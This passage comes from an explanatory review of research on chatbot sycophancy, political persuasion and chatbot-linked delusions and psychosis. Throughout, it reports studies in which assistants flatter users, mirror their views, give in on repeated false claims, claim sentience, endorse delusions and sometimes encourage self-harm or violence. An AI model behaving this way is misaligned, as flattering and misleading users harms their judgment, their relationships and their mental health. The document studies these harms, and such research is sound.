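Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no basis in the persuasion experiments Burn-Murdoch cited, which tested chatbots instructed to persuade. He is right, but this affects the size of the effect more than its direction, since any positive weight would move hardliners towards the centre. The direction would be wrong only if people reacted against the chatbot's replies. Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, but Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots still moderated hardliners when they had information about the user's politics.

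*AI Pandering* (2026) seems to find the opposite. In this audit, language models posed as users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users revealed their views only indirectly. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They adapted most to users with extreme views, and sometimes encouraged them to act on those views.

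Both findings can be true, for the same reason that audits of YouTube could find both bias and moderation in one recommender. Suppose that, on a scale where 0 is the centre, a chatbot would normally answer at 0 but moves to 0.4 for a user at 0.8. It has moved towards the user, as *AI Pandering* reports, but its answer is only half as extreme as the user's view. In Burn-Murdoch's calculation, that answer would pull the user towards the centre. The cases where a chatbot encouraged action are harder to reconcile with moderation, because a user who had only expressed an opinion might take the encouragement as a reason to go further.

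Politically moderate answers can still contain factual errors. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes an audit of four chatbots using more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the share was almost 52%. When answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok's mostly leaned right, the same directions Burn-Murdoch found.

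In June 2026, the psychologists Brady and Finkel replied to the Financial Times in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They don't dispute that chatbots can moderate people's views, but they expect companies that depend on advertising to train this tendency away, because users are more likely to return to a chatbot that validates their grievances. They also point out that the best evidence of chatbots changing minds for the better comes from studies in which researchers told the chatbots to challenge people. Brady and Finkel are predicting how future assistants will behave, so Burn-Murdoch's results can't refute them. Repeating his test on later models would show whether the models' answers are drifting towards what each user already thinks.

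### Repeated claims and long conversations

Asking a question only once can miss an assistant's tendency to give in when a user repeats a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which researchers repeated false statements, such as that a square has five sides, to seven models. The models affirmed the false statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies, and some switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting it.

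In the University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, ChatGPT 3.5 did worst of seven models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. The models were old by the time the study attracted attention. All seven were more likely to give in on obscure subjects. Four corrected every error when given a second chance, but that helps only users who ask for a correction, and someone who believes the false claim has little reason to ask.

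Other tests of climate facts have found models more likely to give up correct answers. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that researchers from UNESCO and University College London could quickly get popular models to abandon established science by disputing their answers.

*SPINE* (2026) puts newer models under sustained pressure with false assumptions and unethical requests. It counts a model as having collapsed if it abandons the correct position or fails to state it at the outset. The collapse rate rose with the number of turns for every model. Some of this rise is unavoidable because the measure is cumulative. A model with a constant 2% chance of giving in on each turn would have collapsed in about a third of conversations after 20 turns.

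Among commercial models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest collapse rates. Models that resisted better were also more likely to return to the correct answer after partly conceding. In the Bayesian model of delusional spirals, a user becomes certain through a long run of supporting replies. An assistant that concedes a point and later returns to the correct answer interrupts that run.

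In April 2026, 404 Media reported on a study in which researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with signs of delusion in chats with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models that scored higher on safety grew more cautious the longer the chats lasted, so length alone does not make every assistant more dangerous.

It is unclear whether sycophancy is declining overall. In its system card for GPT-5, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. But Stanford researchers who tracked known weaknesses of language models found that sycophancy had grown, although nearly half of the weaknesses they studied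 had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them (Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). Both results could be correct, because OpenAI compared two of its own models on its own test.

### Two weeks of real conversation history

Most audits start with an empty conversation or an invented user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of real conversation history instead. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini, asking whatever they would normally ask an assistant. They asked an average of 90 questions each.

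The researchers, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, giving each model either no history, the student's full conversations, or a short memory profile distilled from them. The conflicts came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged the poster to be at fault in all ten, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it did not hint at any wrongdoing by the poster.

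| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles contained far less text than the conversations, but for three of the models they had a much larger effect. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. If so, developers might be able to reduce the effect by rewriting that instruction, without removing memory. Irrelevant history also raised agreement in some models. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when the researchers filled its input with conversations that had nothing to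 do with the user.

The students also rated political explanations written with and without their history. History alone did not bring the explanations closer to the students' views, but they were closer by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred those views. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%.

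The increases are larger than the 7 points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with synthetic profiles, but the two studies tested different models and kinds of question. Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because outside researchers cannot test commercial memory features. They also generated the personal advice after the two weeks ended, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have believed it.

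### Flattery and personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what such advice does to people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all ones where readers had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster on 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

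Three preregistered experiments followed. In the first two, 1,605 Americans imagined themselves in a dispute where most people would blame them, then read a reply that either supported or criticized their actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

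People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Judging from the published confidence intervals, these effects are about 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, up to 2 points for feeling in the right, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about their own quarrels.

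Participants rated the flattering replies as higher in quality and said they were 13% more willing to return for similar advice, but the experiments did not track whether they did. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. People who thought the adviser was objective were more affected, and many described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest".

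The experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried writing neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. The one-point gap is therefore between people who were praised and people who were criticized, and some of it could come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. The researchers also didn't establish who was at fault in the quarrels discussed in the live experiment. Some participants may have been right, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

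### Flattery and political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, added the comparison groups that the experiments on personal conflicts lacked. In the first of their three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate people's views on gun control, to challenge them, or gave it no instructions. A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Hedrih (2026) describes this design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the design to abortion, immigration and healthcare.

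Iyer reports that the flattering chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points. The flattering chatbot's larger effect on certainty is what one would expect if a chatbot mostly gives people more reasons for what they already think.

GPT-4o with no instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. This is weak evidence against the idea that an ordinary political chat radicalizes people. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment was only just sensitive enough to detect the effect of deliberate flattery, and could easily have missed an effect half that size.

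The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts that supported or opposed the person's view, and others agreed or disagreed without giving any facts. The flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme than the challenging one did only when both used facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable but had no detectable effect on opinions. These results fit the gain model, in which agreement alone does not change opinions, and the prediction that a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

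People also considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Users who can't see that a chatbot is selecting what to tell them won't discount what it says, which is the mistake the trusting user made in the Bayesian model.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested that mistake in a setting without politics, using a version of a classic puzzle in which people try to work out a hidden rule for number sequences. In the original, people learn that 2, 4, 6 fits the rule, and many guess "numbers that go up by two". Examples such as 8, 10, 12 seem to confirm this guess, but they would also fit a broader rule such as "any rising numbers". Someone who sees only examples that fit their guess grows more confident without getting any closer to the real rule.

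The 557 participants tried to discover a rule using examples from AI systems. An ordinary language model suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. Participants discovered the real rule five times as often when the examples were chosen at random from everything that fitted it. The default behaviour was harmful in this experiment, though GPT-4o's default had no detectable effect on opinions about gun control. An assistant that helps someone test a private theory may reinforce it even if the same assistant gives balanced answers about public controversies.

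### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that chatbots can correct false beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then used those reasons in trying to change each person's mind over three rounds of conversation. The control group talked to it about something unrelated.

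On average, the conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20%. In the first experiment, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell about 17 points more than in the control group, and roughly a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint. The effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar reduction in belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect does not depend on a special trust in machines. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello and his co-authors varied the model's instructions and found that it still reduced belief under most of them, but not when it could not use facts and evidence. Facts also made people more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, but the flattering chatbots there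 gave users facts that supported their views, while the chatbots in Costello's studies gave facts that contradicted them.

The experiments relied on people agreeing to have the conversation, as Brady and Finkel's objection suggests. Participants didn't have to choose a chatbot that disagreed with them over one that didn't. When people in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had that choice, they preferred the flattering chatbot.

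### Chatbots that promote a position

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models were told to persuade, and on average they moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for, on a scale from 0 to 100.

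The researchers tested several ways of making a model more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions increased it by as much as 27%. Tailoring the arguments to personal details added less than a point. The most persuasive combination moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who were initially opposed. Models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

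In this experiment, giving a model personal details about someone made it little better at changing their mind, at least in a single conversation about a political issue. This matters for fears about memory. Jain and colleagues found that a profile can make a model much more likely to agree with a user, but that does not imply that a profile makes it much more persuasive.

Simply looking something up with a chatbot doesn't seem to misinform people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, compared people who used conversational AI to research political questions with people who used internet search. The two groups gained about the same amount of knowledge.

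### Loneliness and dependence over four weeks

All the experiments on beliefs used one or a few short sessions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial by OpenAI and MIT, which measured well-being instead of beliefs. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

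The differences between these groups were small and sometimes inconsistent. Conversations about personal topics left people slightly lonelier than conversations about topics they chose freely, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The voice versions seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage was smaller among heavy users.

People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. Critics of chatbots usually cite this result. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use it more, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the trial can compare one kind of use with another, but it can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT leaves people better or worse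 off than four weeks without it.

### Why flattery and correction both work

An assistant can make people more extreme in one experiment and less extreme in another because the researchers gave it different instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. They had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it.

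With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in conspiracy theories when it argued for them about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against them. The standard version had very similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from raising belief. People also liked the model better when it promoted the conspiracy theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation afterwards undid the new beliefs.

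Outside the laboratory, users rarely tell an assistant which way to push their views, so the direction depends mostly on how the developer trained it. That direction may vary by subject. On gun control or vaccines, an assistant can draw on a large public record, and developers have reasons to test its answers for accuracy and balance. When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the assistant has only the user's account. The same product could then moderate someone's politics and worsen their private grievances, which would explain why Burn-Murdoch's conclusions about assistants differ so much from those of Cheng and colleagues. No experiment has yet directly compared public issues with personal disputes.

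### Comparison with the experiments on feeds

The effects of chatbots look much larger than those of social media feeds.

| What the researchers changed | Length | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on X's algorithm | About seven weeks | Index of opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Moved hostile posts up or down on X | Ten days | Warmth towards the other party | About 2 points out of 100 |
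| Reduced like-minded content on Facebook | Three months | Eight political attitudes | None detected |
| Flattering chatbot (Rathje and colleagues) | One short conversation | Extremity on a political issue | 2.7 percentage points |
| Persuasive chatbot (Hackenburg and colleagues) | One conversation | Agreement with a political position | 9.4 points out of 100 |
| Chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Three rounds | Belief in that theory | About 17 points out of 100 |
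| Flattering instead of critical chatbot (Cheng and colleagues) | Eight turns | Feeling in the right about a quarrel | About 0.6 standard deviations |

Comparing the chatbot experiments with the feed experiments exaggerates the difference between the technologies. In the chatbot experiments, people gave their full attention to one subject and then answered questions about it, usually straight away. In the feed experiments, only some of the posts people scrolled past were changed, and people answered questions about their general politics days or weeks later. In a fairer test, people would answer questions about gun control immediately after reading ten posts about it.

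Many of the 707 issues in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were also ones on which few people have firm opinions. Most of the feed experiments measured affective polarization, which reflects loyalties that people have held for years. Moving someone 9 points on an unfamiliar policy may be easier than changing how they feel about the other party by 2 points.

The comparison groups also differ. The Facebook and X experiments mostly compared a modified feed with the one people would otherwise have had. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that praised people with one that criticized them, and the persuasion experiments used models with instructions that ordinary assistants don't have. Rathje and colleagues came closest to the feed experiments when they compared GPT-4o without instructions with a chat about pets, and they found no significant change in extremity.

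The chatbot experiments establish the third link in the chain, a change in beliefs, more firmly than the research on recommenders does. A few minutes of conversation can change what people think about a particular subject, and for conspiracy theories the change can last for months. The evidence is equally good for harmful and beneficial changes.

### Missing trials

None of these experiments tested a whole feedback loop. The researchers fixed the chatbot's attitude in advance, so a flattering chatbot flattered people whether or not they became more extreme. The audits that used real user histories show that what users have written can change an assistant's later replies, but they did not measure how those replies affected the users. A test of the loop would have to follow the same people and their assistant for long enough to see whether each changes the other.

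Such a trial would need to leave memory on, since the audits found the largest increases in agreement with it on. It would also need to last for months to show whether the small effects of single conversations fade or accumulate.

Paid online studies will also recruit few people at high risk, such as those who are developing psychosis or who talk to a chatbot for hours every night. Researchers can't ethically assign such people to a flattering assistant, but they could assign some of them to one that is less flattering than the product they already use, much as the Facebook experiment reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it.

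The main obstacle to studying rare harms experimentally is the number of users required. Suppose that one user in 1,000 would develop a serious delusion over six months with the chatbot's memory off, and two in 1,000 would with it on. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 23,500 people in each group. That is far more than most university researchers could recruit and follow for that long, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could run the experiment by switching memory off for a small random share of them.

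## Records of real conversations, usage surveys and reported cases

Someone who believes a chatbot has harmed them can often export all their messages and give them to researchers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 such people, who exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. These logs are the closest view so far of the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

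Some participants answered a survey about chatbots and unintended harm that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred a few more whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

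The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for individual messages, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot implies that it is sentient". A language model then read every message, along with the three before it, and scored how well each code fitted. On a test set of 560 messages, it agreed with most of the human raters 77.9% of the time. It did much worse on some codes, and agreed with people barely more often than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

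The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of messages, the chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient. About half of the users came to believe their own pseudoscientific theories, such as one about how to travel faster than light.

### What followed what

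Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The researchers allow that romance may have kept people talking, or that people may have become romantic when they already intended to talk for a long time.

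Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Users also expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper reports that they encouraged it in 33.3% of cases in a chart, but 17% in the text. The higher figure is probably right, since the introduction also gives the rate as a third, and the 17% looks like the 16.7% discouragement rate repeated by mistake.

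### What a sample of harmed users can't show

Everyone in this study had suffered harm, so there is no comparison group. The 37.5% figure would suggest that flattery helped cause the harm only if chatbots flattered unharmed users less, and the study did not code logs from unharmed heavy users.

Chat logs collected only from people who developed delusions can't show how risky flattery is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot heavily flatters a million people and 100 of them develop delusions. Researchers who study only those 100 will find heavy flattery in every log, although 99.99% of the flattered users did not develop delusions. They would find the same thing even if all 100 would have developed delusions without the flattery.

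The sample probably also leaves out harmed people who still believe what the chatbot told them, because most participants had to realize that something had gone wrong before they could be recruited. Some participants exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so percentages of messages mostly reflect the heaviest users.

The sample is good evidence that widely used chatbots have endorsed delusions across long conversations and, in a few cases, encouraged people to hurt themselves.

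### Whether the chatbots led or followed

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether chatbots influenced their users' beliefs or only echoed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message raises the odds of later ones, by an amount that fades with each turn.

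Influence can take four routes: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each of them to their own later messages. The effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot was the strongest at first, but only about a fifth of it remained one turn later. The chatbot's effect on the user started out weaker, and about two fifths of it remained after a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasted longest, with about three quarters remaining after a turn, and was the largest of the four when averaged over whole conversations. A model with all four routes fitted the logs much better than one without the route from chatbot to user.

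A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could other processes. Suppose a user stays awake all night and becomes more manic by the hour. A chatbot that elaborates on every hint of a delusion may put it into words before the user does. Its messages would then predict the user's next ones even if the user would have developed the same delusion without it. Mehta and colleagues accept that prediction is necessary for a causal effect but does not prove one, and that the decisive experiment would be unethical.

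The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. The labels record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not how extreme it was, and a long reply has more room for an endorsement than a short question. The chatbots' higher rate therefore might not mean that they went further than the users, which would be a gain above 1.

If a chatbot sustains a delusion by staying consistent with its earlier messages, starting a new conversation should help, because the model no longer has those messages as input. A memory feature would weaken this remedy, and some users carry text over themselves. One of Moore and colleagues' participants had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations.

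### OpenAI's estimates

Only the companies can search all their users' conversations for signs of trouble. The rates in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
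|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows can't be added up, because one person may show several signs. The two suicide figures are also defined differently, since the figure for messages includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

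Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* says the 560,000 people were turning to ChatGPT for mental health help. OpenAI's figure is for people whose messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency, whatever they had asked about. It isn't an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed, and many of these people may have been ill before they used it.

Small errors matter a great deal at rates this low. OpenAI's system flagged 7 in every 10,000 users for psychosis or mania. If only one of the seven was a real case, the system would have wrongly flagged just 6 of the other 9,999 users, an excellent record for a medical test. The system could also miss real cases. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

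ChatGPT has since grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2025 rate for psychosis or mania, that would be about 840,000 people a week, but both the models and the users have changed since then.

The company also reported that an updated GPT-5 gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations. On a deliberately hard test, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. Neither result measures how the users fared. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

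### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic's main figures are rates per conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could usually see what Claude wrote but not what the user did afterwards.

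About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of that belief. The researchers estimate that, at Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily.

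The share of users affected depends on how the severe conversations are spread among them, as well as on the rate per conversation. If everyone has 20 conversations a week and the severe ones fall at random, about 1.5% of users have at least one that week. If the severe ones all come from users whose every conversation is severe, only 0.076% of users are affected. The study examined each conversation separately, so its results can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

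About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. This fits the suggestion that an assistant that is balanced on public questions may do worse with private quarrels.

In the conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, Claude seldom invented things. More often it validated what the user already believed, and the user then built on that validation. The distortion grew during most of these conversations, whereas most audits of YouTube did not find a similar escalation in its recommendations. But the sample included only conversations that reached a moderate or severe level. Conversations that get worse are more likely to reach that level, so escalation would be common in the sample even if it were rare overall.

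Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but less often when they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. This supports the concern that training on ratings rewards flattery. However, when Anthropic chose replies using scores from a model of human preferences, harmful replies became neither much more nor much less common.

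The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. That was just after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise took several months, and the people who leave ratings may also have changed.

### Surveys of users

Surveys can directly estimate how many people use AI for emotional support. Moore and colleagues cite nationally representative surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In Britain, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes every week. The University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites figures from RAND, a research institute, in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use generative AI for mental health advice. Psychosis most often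 begins at those ages.

These surveys measure how many people could be exposed, not how many have changed their beliefs. Asking people whether a chatbot has made them more accurate or more deluded is unreliable, because someone with a delusion believes it. In Anthropic's data, most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended, so they would probably say in a survey that Claude had helped them see clearly.

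### Psychiatric records

Clinicians can judge whether a belief is a delusion. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a search of records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, from December 2022 to April 2026, for words such as "ChatGPT". The search found relevant notes for 73 patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, an informal name for psychotic symptoms that a chatbot seems to bring on or worsen. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use.

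The hospital treated 215,712 mental health patients in that period (Lee, 2026, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*), so the 28 patients were 0.013% of the total, or about one in 7,700. This is probably too low, because clinicians who never ask about chatbots won't record anything about them. The rate can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because the total includes patients who had never used a chatbot, and most chatbot users are not psychiatric patients.

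In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot had mainly amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had. In three, it seemed to have triggered symptoms in someone who had none before. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 who used chatbots without apparent harm. This may be because people are especially easy to influence while a delusion is still forming, but it may also be because clinicians ask new patients more questions about their habits.

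Most of the cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper connects this with the model's sycophancy, but far more people were also using ChatGPT by then.

A similar search in the Central Denmark Region found 38 patients whose use of chatbots seemed to have made their illness worse. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

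### Individual cases

Case reports provide the detail that these counts lack, but the cases usually have several possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. She had gone 36 hours without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant when she began asking GPT-4o whether her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. It warned her that a full copy of him was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it assured her that she wasn't crazy, and hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

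She recovered with antipsychotic medication, but her doctor later stopped it and restarted the stimulant. The delusions returned three months after the first episode, following another period of poor sleep. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second episode developed largely without its encouragement.

In other cases, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old whose chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She reached hospital with a fever and total insomnia, and her doctors also investigated physical causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis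 in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

### Whether chatbots cause illness or shape it

One view is that chatbots mostly give people who are already ill a new subject for their delusions. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper about patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and nobody thinks such machines caused their illness. Pierre and colleagues' patient had a mood disorder and a lifelong tendency towards magical thinking, and a chatbot contributed little to her second episode.

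Coincidence alone would also produce many alarming stories. Suppose 25 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, whatever technology they use. Among 800 million ChatGPT users, that would be 200,000 people a year. Many would have talked to the chatbot about their strange new ideas, and it would have agreed with some of those ideas.

The opposing view emphasizes that a chatbot replies, whereas a television can feature in a delusion but can't answer questions about it or add to it. After reading the first patient's chat logs, Pierre and colleagues concluded that the chatbot had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. Mehta and colleagues add that mild delusional ideas are fairly common in the general population and become an illness when a person grows certain of them, preoccupied with them and distressed. A chatbot that increased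 certainty and preoccupation could turn a harmless idea into one that needs treatment.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The chair of psychiatry at Michigan's medical centre says that psychosis often starts when something like a drug or a breakup triggers it in a person who was already vulnerable. A chatbot could also be a trigger, and so a cause of the episode, even if most people could have the same conversation safely. Showing that the person was already vulnerable, or that the chatbot was agreeable, therefore doesn't settle whether the chatbot helped cause the episode.

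To judge a chatbot's effect, we need to know whether the person would have become as ill, as soon, without it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or even make it worse. The reports do fall short of proof, but some worsening is likely, given the experiments in which flattery made healthy people more certain and the logs of chatbots confirming delusions. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability is much weaker, and the three Vanderbilt patients without earlier symptoms may have had unrecorded risks.

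### Lawsuits and violence

Families have asked courts to decide whether chatbots caused harm. Moore and colleagues mention the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, 14, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, who had used ChatGPT. Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. A month later, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

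These filings are allegations, and a settlement would not establish what caused the harm. Even a verdict would concern one person and one product, so it could not show how common such harm is. Lawsuits can still reveal evidence that a company would otherwise keep private. OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, which is relevant to all of these lawsuits, and says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it is working to make them more reliable.

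In 2023, a British judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years. Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion on the app Replika, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. Hilliard found that Chail had acted on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The sentence did not depend on whether Chail would have gone ahead without the chatbot's encouragement.

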